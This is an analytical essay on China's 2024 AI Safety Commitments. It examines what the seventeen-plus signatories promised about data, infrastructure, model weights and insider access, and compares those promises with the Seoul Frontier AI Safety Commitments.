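# Security and Access in China's AI Safety Commitments: What the Signatories Promised and What They Have Shown

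## What are China's AI Safety Commitments, and who signed them?

China's AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) are a voluntary pledge by Chinese technology companies to manage the risks of the AI they build and run. Seventeen companies signed in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body guided by the industry ministry, published the text. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, dates the signing to 24 December.

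The pledge commits signatories to six things: setting up safety teams, testing their models before release, protecting training data and user data, securing their hardware and software, telling the public what their models can and cannot do, and studying the risks of newer kinds of AI. The English version, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), calls this "industry self-regulation" in its preamble; the Chinese term, 产业自律, is closer to "industry self-discipline". The companies accept oversight by "all stakeholders", but the text names no regulator and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. Concordia AI still judged the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken, because most of the country's leading developers had signed.

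### The ministry, the think tank and the alliance

The pledge is an industry initiative in which companies promised self-discipline to the AIIA, but it came from a ministry think tank. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments and issued them through the alliance, according to its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT also serves as the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to the statement with which CAICT presented the expanded version of the pledge, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025).

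Such backing does not make the pledge law, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that it still gives the promises weight, since Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Companies also have a practical reason to take the pledge seriously, because CAICT deals with them in other roles. It runs a safety benchmark for large models, leads work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, and is building a database of AI vulnerabilities. CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. However, nothing in the commitments entitles CAICT or the AIIA to enter a company, read its access logs or punish it.

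Pledges of this kind can also foreshadow regulation, and the AIIA, which dates from 2017, has drafted one before. On 31 May 2019 it released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry and invited comments until 30 June, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The draft has eighteen articles in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), most of them broad ethical principles. The two that touch on security call for systems that resist tampering and stay under control throughout their life, and for developers to guard against data leaks.

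Singer regards that pledge, together with recommendations from AIIA working groups under CAICT officials, as the foundation of China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates those regulations to 2021 and 2022. The 2019 draft mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes, so whatever it contributed must have been general ideas, such as transparency and testing algorithms for discrimination. A company that signed a pledge in 2024 therefore had some reason to expect parts of it to become binding rules, but no way of knowing which parts or when.

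The pledge also had a foreign audience. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments had announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, with 16 companies, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them. Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because the two share language. The translation of the 2025 version also suggests a foreign audience. Its preamble describes self-discipline as earning the trust of the international community, while the Chinese original refers to the trust of society (社会信任).

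### The signatories

The published list gives legal entities, some of which a foreign reader would not recognise.

| Legal entity on the list | Familiar name | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. | Alibaba | E-commerce, cloud, Qwen models |
| Beijing Baidu Network Technology Co., Ltd. | Baidu | Search, Ernie models |
| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co., Ltd. | Volcano Engine | ByteDance's cloud arm |
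| Beijing Megvii Technology Co., Ltd. | Megvii | Computer vision |
| Beijing Zero One Everything Technology Co., Ltd. | 01.AI | Language-model start-up |
| Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. | DeepSeek | Language models |
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. | Zhipu | Language models (GLM) |
| Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology Co., Ltd. | 4Paradigm | AI for businesses |
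| Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, chips, cloud |
| iFlytek Co., Ltd. | iFlytek | Speech recognition, language models |
| Ant Technology Group Co., Ltd. | Ant Group | Payments (Alipay) |
| 360 Security Technology Co., Ltd. | Qihoo 360 | Security software |
| Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. | SenseTime | Computer vision, language models |
| Shanghai Xiyu Technology Co., Ltd. | MiniMax | Language-model start-up |
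| Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Co., Ltd. | Tencent | WeChat, games, Hunyuan models |
| China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd. | China Telecom's AI company | Subsidiary of a state telecoms operator |
| China Mobile Communications Group Co., Ltd. | China Mobile | State telecoms operator |

"DeepQuest" is a literal translation of 深度求索, DeepSeek's Chinese name. The signing company is a Beijing one, although DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

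China Mobile signed as a group. ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, signed only through Volcano Engine, which sells computing and access to models. China Telecom signed only through its AI company. The commitments have no clause on parents, subsidiaries or sister companies, and the first point concerns risk assessment "within the enterprise", which, read literally, means only the company that signed. If data leaked from another part of ByteDance, the group could argue that the commitments didn't cover it.

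I doubt that companies usually chose the signing entity to limit their promise. CAICT's 2026 report thanks the same three entities that signed for Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu: Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, Alibaba (China) and Beijing Baidu Network Technology. These seem to be the companies through which each group ordinarily deals with CAICT. Observers also attribute the signatures to the brands, and since no court will enforce the pledge, breaking it would mainly put the brand's reputation at risk. The choice of entity still matters when assessing evidence, because a security policy or audit that covers Volcano Engine's cloud does not necessarily cover the people and machines that train models elsewhere in ByteDance.

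Moonshot AI and StepFun, both model developers, are not on the list. Moonshot is the Alibaba-backed start-up behind the Kimi models, and in January 2025 Singer named it alongside DeepSeek as a maker of reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. The companies have made no promise here that they could be measured against, but their absence is not evidence of weak security.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found their names on a new website that CAICT and the AIIA had launched for the commitments. The five additions brought the total to 22 signatories, and CAICT gave the same figure in January 2026.

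Concordia AI's count of 22 signatories includes all 17 of the original companies, DeepSeek among them, but there is some confusion over whether DeepSeek is still a signatory. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a "second round" of commitments in the summer of 2025. A reader's comment beneath the article disputes this, saying that the second round was a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed. The 2025 Framework was issued in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Either way, DeepSeek did not withdraw its earlier signature by staying out of the second round.

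### What a developer has to protect

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, which are learned during training. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying its weights takes no more than copying any other large file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

According to *Red Lines* (2026), a paper on the risks of Chinese AI to US national security, at least seven Chinese developers release capable systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Published weights don't need protection from theft, but the same developers also hold unpublished weights that could still be stolen, such as those of unfinished versions, versions without safeguards, and models they offer only as a paid service.

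Model weights are one of several things an attacker might want to steal or damage. Training data may contain trade secrets or personal information, and an attacker can distort the finished model by adding false material to the data, a technique called data poisoning. Other targets include user data, such as chats and uploaded files, and internal systems, such as source code, training clusters, administrators' consoles, and the passwords and keys that open them.

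A firewall does little against insiders, meaning employees, interns, contractors or executives, because they already have legitimate access. The main defence against them is access control, the rules and technical measures that determine who may read, change or use a system, a model or data. In its advice on running AI systems, CAICT recommends the principle of least privilege, under which each account receives only the rights its work requires, and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password.

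A published model still needs all of these protections around the service that runs it. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a popular tool that organisations use to run DeepSeek's public weights on their own computers. By default, Ollama's server opened a network port without checking users' identity, so a stranger could connect from outside and extract sensitive material or take the service offline.

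The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both safety and security, which makes the commitments harder to interpret. Safety concerns harm that an AI system causes, such as dangerous advice or actions beyond human control, while security concerns attacks on the system, such as theft, tampering and intrusion. DigiChina translated the word as "secure/safe" in 2019. The first commitment calls for "safety teams" in the 2024 English version and "security and safety teams" in the 2025 version. Concordia AI reports that the first five commitments did not change, so the 2025 wording is a fuller translation of the same promise.

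A company that announces an *anquan* team may mean people who test a chatbot for harmful answers, people who guard servers, or both. It may also mean people who keep politically sensitive material out of the chatbot's answers, which Singer and colleagues describe as the main focus of the *anquan* assessments in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Only details of the team's work can show whether it protects weights and user data.

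### Timeline, May 2024 to November 2026

- May 2024: Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, agree to the Seoul Commitments.
- 24 December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies sign the AI Safety Commitments.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model and draws worldwide attention. In the same month outside researchers find a DeepSeek database open to the internet.
- February 2025: CnAISDA launches in Paris, with CAICT among its members.
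- 15 March 2025: CAICT's deadline for signatories to report how they carry out the pledge.
- July 2025: Eighteen companies disclose practices. On 26 July CAICT and its partners present the seven-point 2025 Framework in Shanghai.
- January 2026: CAICT counts 22 signatories.
- July 2026: Thirty-one companies, Tencent and Baidu among them, sign a separate voluntary pact on AI agents and personal data, according to Sina's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).
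- September 2026: Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, and Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model.
- October 2026: Concordia AI reports on a new safety department at ByteDance and on new Chinese export controls on AI.
- 4 November 2026: CAICT and 19 other founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launch a self-discipline convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists stronger security defences among its eight measures, and the companies again accept oversight by industry associations and the public.

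## What do the commitments say about security and access?

Three of the six commitments deal directly with security and access. Commitment I covers who is responsible inside the company, Commitment III covers data, and Commitment IV covers the machines and software that run AI systems. Singer found the pledge's security requirements for data and infrastructure more comprehensive than those in the Seoul Commitments. These requirements are also very general, and in places the Chinese and English versions differ in meaning.

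The 2025 Framework has text in both languages and kept the first five commitments, so its Chinese text is a good guide to what the original signatories promised.

### Commitment I: who is in charge

Under Commitment I, a signatory sets up a specialised team for risk assessment and safety governance, and names a person responsible for *anquan* (明确安全负责人). The English version uses "leader" for 负责人, which is an ordinary word for the person in charge. The commitment doesn't specify a rank, so a company could name its chief executive or the head of a five-person team.

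Someone responsible for restricting access to a model or a database needs enough rank to refuse colleagues. CAICT said in January 2026 that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business unit, while managing AI systems also involves the IT, research and legal departments, and that a small department struggles to get a large organization to act.

Signatories also promise to set "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese phrase, 符合实际需求, means "in line with actual needs", and each company judges its own needs. Neither the Chinese nor the English version defines "baseline", which could mean a level of risk that the company will not accept or a minimum set of protections for every system. CAICT's 2026 advice on model development is closer to the second meaning, since it links baselines to a common security architecture and entry standards. Without a definition, a company could keep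 the promise with a baseline that requires encryption of all its weights or with one that deals only with harmful answers.

The English and Chinese versions also differ on open source. The English refers to "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which might include a company's use of other people's open-source software. The Chinese (开源时采取相应的安全措施) commits a company to taking corresponding safety measures when it releases something as open source. Singer identified this line as a difference from the Seoul Commitments, in an area where Chinese models such as DeepSeek's are especially competitive.

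The commitment gives no example of an appropriate measure. Access control cannot protect weights that anyone can download, and CAICT has written that simple back-end protections are hard to apply to open-source AI. The remaining options are steps before release, such as testing the model, publishing it in stages or holding back a dangerous version. A company that holds back a version must also keep it from leaking, which the clause does not mention.

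The broadest promise in Commitment I is to manage risk "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle". A company that does this should have considered the theft of weights during training. However, the promise is only to have a process, so a company could list theft as a risk and decide that its existing safeguards were good enough, without changing anything.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can see a company's baselines and the name of its safety lead if it publishes them, and the documents released with an open-weight model may describe its tests. But only people inside the company can tell whether the safety team has any say over who can access the training cluster.

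### Commitment III: training data and operational data

Commitment III covers two kinds of data and treats them differently. For training data, the only danger it names is poisoning. Signatories promise to have data protection policies and technical measures, to detect poisoning, and to keep the data accurate and reliable. In the English version, the technical measures are for detecting poisoning, but the Chinese version lists them separately, so they could also be measures against theft.

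The explicit promise of encryption and access control applies only to operational data. CAICT went further in a report on AI risk governance published in the same month as the pledge. It advised developers to use privacy-preserving computing during training, so that unauthorised people and organisations cannot access the training data.

Operational data is what a service handles in use, such as chats and uploaded files. In a literal translation of the main sentence on this data, signatories commit to apply encrypted storage and access control to it, so that people can access business secrets, user privacy and uploaded knowledge bases only with authorisation, and AI models do not unlawfully output them. A knowledge base is a collection of documents that a user gives a model to consult, such as a firm's manuals or case files.

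| Chinese | Literal meaning | English version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 业务数据 | Business or operational data | "operational data" | None of substance |
| 加密存储与访问控制 | Encrypted storage and access control | "Encrypt operational data and enforce access controls" | The Chinese promises encryption only in storage |
| 仅在授权下访问 | Accessed only with authorisation | "access is restricted to authorized use only" | The English also limits what people do with their access |
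| 不被人工智能模型非法输出 | Not unlawfully output by AI models | "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" | The Chinese concerns only the secrets, privacy and knowledge bases just listed |

Encrypted storage prevents someone who steals a disk from reading it without the key. It doesn't protect data travelling between a user and the company's servers, and it does little against a person who logs in with a valid account, because the system normally decrypts the data for that person. In its 2026 advice, CAICT, which drafted the pledge, recommends encrypting data both in transit and in storage. The Chinese wording of the pledge therefore covers only part of what CAICT considers good practice.

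The difference between authorised access and authorised use matters most for employees. The Chinese wording requires authorisation for access. The English wording would also rule out an employee with permission to open customers' files reading them out of curiosity, because nobody authorised that use. Neither version specifies who gives the authorisation. It could be the user, by accepting the terms of service, or a manager, by assigning rights to accounts.

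Commitment III also does not specify an attacker, so its authorisation requirement applies equally to hackers, other customers and the company's own staff. This is the closest the pledge comes to a limit on employees. The commitment is a promise about results, since the Chinese verb is 确保 ("ensure"). If strangers read users' chats, the company has broken the promise even if its policy prohibited this.

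Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company has broken its promise to control access, for example when anyone can open one of its databases without a password. Confirming that a company is keeping the promise is much harder, because a database that outsiders cannot open may still be open to every employee.

### Commitment IV: the infrastructure

Under Commitment IV, signatories promise to monitor and protect software and hardware, run penetration tests, and prepare for security incidents. In a penetration test, people working for the company try to break into its systems to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The commitment appears to be aimed mainly at intruders, although good monitoring could also catch an employee who moves unusually large files.

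It is unclear how much of a company's infrastructure this covers. The commitment's title refers to infrastructure in general, but the promise to monitor and protect applies to software and hardware "used in AI system deployments". Deployment (部署) normally means putting a model into service, so the promise may not cover the computers on which a company trains and stores unfinished models, where unreleased weights are likely to be. The promises on penetration tests and incident response are not limited to deployments.

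A company can read the commitment broadly. According to CAICT, iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and runs penetration tests on it, as well as on its public interfaces and administration console. The company checks for flaws such as interfaces that accept unauthorised requests.

The penetration tests must be "regular and dynamic", but the commitment sets no interval, so testing once a year would qualify, as would testing every week. Signatories also promise to "identify and report" weaknesses. Neither language version specifies who receives these reports, but they are most likely internal reports to management. The incident plan must include emergency procedures, a division of responsibility and improvements after an incident. The commitment does not require companies to set a deadline for closing a leak or to notify the users whose data leaked.

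Companies rarely have reason to share their penetration test reports with outsiders, and the commitment does not call for a summary or an outside audit. Outsiders can learn more from an incident. A researcher who reports a vulnerability can measure how long the company takes to fix it, and if the company publishes an account afterwards, others can judge whether it fixed the cause.

### Commitments II, V and VI

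Commitment II is about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. CAICT uses the term broadly in its December 2024 report to include attacks on software, hardware and data, so a signatory's red team might well look for ways to steal a model. But for large models, the commitment gives priority to reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance. It also applies only before a release or an update, so employees could use a new model internally for months before anyone had to test it.

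In Commitment V, signatories promise to disclose their "safety and security governance measures", which could include rules on access. But the details that follow concern the model's capabilities, uses, limitations and risks. A company could therefore reasonably claim to have complied if it described its model thoroughly and published only a general account of its security.

In the 2024 version of Commitment VI, signatories promise to research bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and in embodied AI such as robots. The commitment adds no protection for the signatories' own systems.

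### Do "business secrets" include a developer's own weights?

Only Commitment III mentions business secrets (商业秘密). The phrase could cover a developer's unreleased weights, which are secret and valuable. If it does, signatories have promised to encrypt those weights and control access to them. If it covers only secrets held in operational data, no clause specifically protects weights.

The structure of the sentence favours the narrow reading. It applies encryption and access control to operational data, with the purpose of protecting secrets. Operational data comes from running a service rather than from training, which produces the weights. The other two listed items, user privacy and uploaded knowledge bases, are things users entrust to the company.

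The Chinese sentence also supports the narrow sense of 商业秘密, because it bars models from unlawfully outputting any of the three items. A chatbot might repeat one customer's secret to another, but it does not normally output its own weights. This argument is weaker in English, where the promise about outputs is a separate sentence. CAICT's December 2024 report also uses 商业秘密 in the narrow sense. It warns that careless input by people and organisations can leak private personal information and business secrets.

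There are good grounds for the broad reading too. The Chinese text identifies the privacy as users' privacy and the knowledge bases as uploaded by users, but it doesn't specify whose "business secrets" it means, so they could include the developer's. CAICT, which drafted the pledge, also used the term in connection with stolen weights in the same report, in the month the companies signed. It warned that someone could steal, copy or alter a model's core structure and weights, and that this would leak intellectual property and business secrets.

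Commitment III promises encryption and access control only for operational data, so weights must be operational data as well as business secrets to be covered. This is much harder to argue. CAICT's report discusses data and models under separate headings, and it advises developers to encrypt core parameters and weights under the heading for models. CAICT therefore knew of the measure, yet the pledge doesn't include it. The narrow reading, which excludes weights, is therefore the better one, and a company that guarded its own weights badly could rely on it to claim that it hadn't broken Commitment III.

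Even on the narrow reading, the commitment might cover some weights. A signatory that sells cloud computing may store its customers' models. Those weights are the customers' business secrets and arguably part of the data that the service handles. The company would then have promised to protect its customers' models but not its own.

### What the text leaves out

Neither language version of the commitments mentions model weights. But signers of the Seoul Commitments pledged security measures for them, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

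The pledge doesn't mention insiders either. Commitment III implicitly limits employees' access to operational data, but the signatories don't promise to vet staff, apply least privilege, or withdraw access when employees leave. CAICT's December 2024 report says, in a passage on managing personnel, that employees should recognise and reduce AI risks, but it doesn't address the risk that employees themselves might pose.

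Signatories do not promise to keep usage logs, which record who opened a file or ran a model and when. Without logs, a company may never find out that an employee misused legitimate access. Signatories also do not promise to require a second person's approval for sensitive actions, such as copying weights out of a secure system. The commitments set no special limits on executives, who may be able to order subordinates to give them access or switch off a control.

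The commitments give no deadlines for setting up the team, running the first penetration test or repairing a weakness. They also set no measurable thresholds, such as a maximum number of people with access to a model or a level of attack that the defences must withstand. Two companies with very different security could therefore both claim to have kept every commitment.

The pledge is specific about some measures, such as encrypted storage, penetration tests and the contents of an incident plan, so it could easily have included a short line on model weights or employees' access. One could argue that such details belong in technical standards or a company's own rules rather than in a two-page pledge. CAICT's 2026 advice does include some of them, such as fine-grained permissions for access to both models and data. Signatories may also do much more than they promised.

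### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 Framework did not add such a line, and its access and infrastructure clauses stayed substantially the same. The English differs in small ways, with "safety" becoming "security and safety" in several places and the "database" that users upload becoming a "knowledge base".

Commitment VI changed more. It no longer mentions agents, embodied AI, bias or discrimination. Companies are now to step up their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (CAICT's Chinese text has 滥用, "abuse" or "misuse"). Concordia AI pointed out that the Framework does not define these risks. CAICT's Yu Xiaohui gave some indication of them at the session where CAICT and its partners released the Framework, warning that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

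Preventing misuse depends partly on protecting model weights from theft, but the Framework does not connect the two. A company could carry out the new Commitment VI entirely by controlling what its customers ask a model to do.

Commitment VII, on international cooperation, is new. Companies promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety, share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks, and support public education and training. A developer could use these exchanges to explain how it protects its model weights, but is not obliged to.

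There is no sign of a further revision in 2026. CAICT's January report still cites the 2024 commitments and the 2025 Framework. No headline in Concordia AI's newsletter from May to the end of October announces a new version, though a small amendment might not have made a headline.

The chair's statement from the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, published in 央视新闻's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), calls on leading AI companies to fit their models with the necessary guardrails and to deploy frontier models safely. That passage doesn't refer to the pledge or add anything to it.

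### Four invented cases

The following cases are hypothetical. In each, the question is whether a company that signed the pledge has broken it. The people involved have not promised the AIIA anything, although they may be breaking the law.

If a company leaves a database of chats connected to the internet without a password and a stranger reads them, the company has broken Commitment III in both language versions, because chats are operational data and nobody authorised the stranger to read them. If the chats were unencrypted, the company has also broken its promise to encrypt them.

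A company that leaves a database open also breaks Commitment IV if it had never run a penetration test or had no plan for dealing with a leak. Monitoring and penetration tests ought to find an open database, but a company can do both and still miss one. The closest real example is DeepSeek's exposed database of January 2025.

*An employee reads chats without needing to.* Suppose a support engineer looks up a neighbour's conversations. If the engineer got around a restriction, the company failed to ensure that access happened only with authorisation, and it broke Commitment III. If the engineer's account could already open any user's chats, the company can argue under the Chinese wording that the engineer had authorisation. That argument is harder to make under the English wording, because the permission was for support work and this use was not authorised.

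The pledge has no rule on which language version prevails, but the signatories are Chinese companies and would probably rely on the Chinese text. A user might reply that the Chinese text can also be read as requiring the user's authorisation. The dispute might never arise, because without logs the user and the company might not find out what the engineer did.

Suppose an engineer who works on a model, and has permission to open its files, takes a copy of the unreleased weights to a competitor. This does not break Commitment III on the narrow reading of business secrets. It might on the broad reading, but only if weights count as operational data. Even then, the company could point out that the engineer had authorised access.

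If the stolen copy came from a system in service that the company did not monitor at all, the company broke Commitment IV, but the promise to monitor may not apply to a training cluster. A company that had never considered theft would also have trouble showing that it managed risk throughout development, as Commitment I requires. If it had considered theft and chosen weak safeguards, it would not clearly have broken any clause.

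*An executive with full authorised access uses an unreleased model to pick investments for a personal account.* Nobody has broken into a system, copied any weights or read a user's data, so Commitments III and IV do not apply. Commitment II does not apply either, because the company has not released the model. Such conduct is hard to reconcile with the preamble's principle of "AI for good", but the preamble contains no rule about who may use a model or for what.

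The 2025 version of Commitment VI could make a difference if the executive used the model for something far more dangerous, such as work on a biological weapon. Private investing doesn't really count as a "high-risk scenario". The only other commitment that could make a difference is Commitment I, if the company had never considered misuse by its own leadership as a risk. But the person responsible for raising that risk might report to the executive or be the executive.

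## How do they differ from the Seoul Commitments on model weights and insiders?

Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promised to protect their unreleased model weights, including from their own staff. The Chinese pledge, which followed seven months later, contains no such promise. Elmgren and colleagues describe the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, which is fair for red-teaming and for telling the public about a model's limits, but not for protecting weights.

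### What signers of the Seoul Commitments promised about weights

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, mentions model weights twice. The first mention is in a list of best practices that the companies commit to implement, which includes investing in cybersecurity and "insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights.

The second mention is in paragraph III, on keeping severe risks within limits. Companies are to explain how they will choose and carry out measures to reduce risk, and one example is "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

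Neither passage requires very much. A company can keep the first promise by spending any amount of money on security. That promise also specifies no safeguards, so a company could choose strict access rules and detailed logs or something much weaker. Paragraph III does not define "robust", and it requires companies to describe their controls rather than to reach a given level of protection. Both promises apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

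Even so, the Seoul wording would change the result in one of the invented cases above, where an engineer takes unreleased weights to a competitor. A company bound only by the Chinese pledge could probably argue that it had broken no clause. A signer of the Seoul Commitments that had no safeguards against insiders would have broken its promise even before the theft. A signer that had invested seriously in safeguards would have kept its promise even if the engineer got past them.

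The Seoul Commitments do less to address an executive who uses an unreleased model to pick investments. The insider clause protects model weights, and an executive can use the model this way without copying them. Signatories also promise to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks, but the commitments concern severe risks, and private profit is unlikely to count as one.

### Thresholds and the safety framework

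Signers of the Seoul Commitments also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, each company sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and says what it will do if a model reaches one. A threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. In the extreme, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

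The closest Chinese equivalent is the promise to set "realistic" risk baselines. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, cites the Chinese commitments for reference where a Chinese company has no framework of its own. It quotes the promise on baselines under risk tolerance, but enters "Not Applicable" under the next heading, which covers how a company makes that tolerance measurable.

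Published frameworks also let outsiders read about companies' weight security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All but the one from the South Korean company Naver cover the security of model weights. Three of the twelve lack capability thresholds, so not every published framework delivers everything the Seoul text asks for.

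Under the Seoul Commitments, companies may withhold details from the public that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments. A developer could therefore keep most of its insider safeguards out of the public document, but it would be expected to show them to a trusted party. The Chinese pledge has no comparable arrangement for confidential disclosure.

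### Is the Chinese pledge stronger on security?

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | Cybersecurity and "robust security controls" | No specific promise |
| Insiders | Investment in safeguards for weights | Only the general limit on access to operational data |
| Training data | No specific promise | Protection policies, detection of poisoning |
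| User and operational data | No specific promise | Encryption and access control |
| Infrastructure | Cybersecurity to protect weights | Monitoring and regular penetration tests |
| Security incidents | No specific promise | Emergency procedures, assigned responsibility, later improvements |
| Vulnerabilities that outsiders find | Incentives to find and report them | No specific promise |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" safety measures |
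| Intolerable risk | Thresholds, and no deployment if risk stays above them | "Realistic" baselines |

In January 2025, Singer judged that the Chinese pledge has more comprehensive security requirements for data and infrastructure than the Seoul Commitments. This is clearly right about data, because the Seoul text contains no promise about training data or users' chats. A company that left a database of chats open would have broken Commitment III of the Chinese pledge, but no specific Seoul promise.

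Singer is also right about infrastructure, though by a smaller margin. The penetration tests and incident plans in the Chinese pledge are concrete measures, while "cybersecurity" in the Seoul text could include both or neither. However, the Chinese promise to monitor and protect systems may cover only deployed systems, and unreleased weights are often stored elsewhere. The Seoul text also has a useful measure that the Chinese pledge lacks, an incentive for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. Outside researchers found DeepSeek's open database.

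This judgement does not extend to security as a whole. A signatory could encrypt its users' files, test its servers every month and have an excellent incident plan while letting hundreds of employees copy its best unreleased model. The Seoul Commitments contain fewer security measures, but those measures cover model weights, whose theft is hardest to undo because a company cannot recall a copied file the way it can close an exposed database or change stolen passwords.

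The Seoul Commitments have no counterpart to the Chinese clause on open source, but publishing a model's weights is presumably a way of deploying it, so the Seoul rule against deploying a model above the thresholds should apply. The Seoul Commitments would then be stricter about an open-weight model that dangerous, because they would require the developer to hold it back, while the Chinese pledge requires only "appropriate" measures.

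### Why might the Chinese text leave out weights?

Any explanation of the difference is partly inference. One possible reason is that many Chinese developers publish their model weights, and a company that does so may see little point in promising to guard them. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, describes Chinese open-weight models as "unavoidable" in global competition.

Meta's case counts against this explanation. Meta signed the Seoul Commitments and covers weight security in its framework, even though it has released model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged the company to be more cautious about releasing them.

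Singer offers an economic explanation for a different omission, the lack of red lines. China wants AI to boost its economy, and after the technology crackdown of the COVID years the government wanted to avoid appearing to overregulate. This explanation applies less easily to weights, because securing them protects a company's investment, while a red line can stop a product. Still, strict access rules cost money and slow researchers down, so the economic motive may have played some part.

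Chinese experts may also worry more about other risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, based on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards body released in September 2025. Securing unreleased weights does not prevent the abuse of a model that anyone can already download. But the framework appeared nine months after the pledge, and CAICT was warning about stolen weights in the month that companies signed, so the pledge's drafters almost certainly knew about the problem.

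The range of companies may be a simpler explanation. The Seoul Commitments apply only to frontier AI, while the Chinese pledge applies to AI in general, and its signatories include Megvii and China Mobile. Nearly all the signatories handle data and run servers, but a clause on unreleased frontier weights would matter to only some. This is also a guess, and an incomplete one, because such a clause would have placed very little burden on the others.

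### The three Chinese companies that signed both

Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the original signers, now calls itself Z.ai. According to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, the company became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments had also approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

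Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added MiniMax and 01.AI to its list, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that the government added organisations that day and shows no change since. METR also counts four additions to the original 16, so there is little doubt that MiniMax signed.

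Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the Seoul Commitments and the Chinese pledge. Under the Seoul Commitments, they promised to invest in protecting their model weights from insiders, a promise the Chinese pledge does not contain. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent are not among the 20 signers of the Seoul Commitments, so they have made no such promise.

### Have they published the frameworks they promised?

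Z.ai had not published a framework by June 2026, although it had described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress" in a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In November, the institute listed the framework as published in one of its indicators, in almost the same words. Z.ai gave the same answer again for the December edition of the index.

The December index nevertheless urged Z.ai to publicise its full safety framework, and METR's list from the same month includes no Chinese company. The 2026 index confirms that Z.ai signed the Seoul Commitments and that its framework "is not published". Z.ai's survey answer had also changed to "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

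The November entry most likely repeated what the company had reported about itself. The survey had no option for a framework that existed only inside the company, so Z.ai may have chosen "published" for an internal document. Alternatively, Z.ai may have published something and later withdrawn it, but METR's list and the December recommendation make this less likely.

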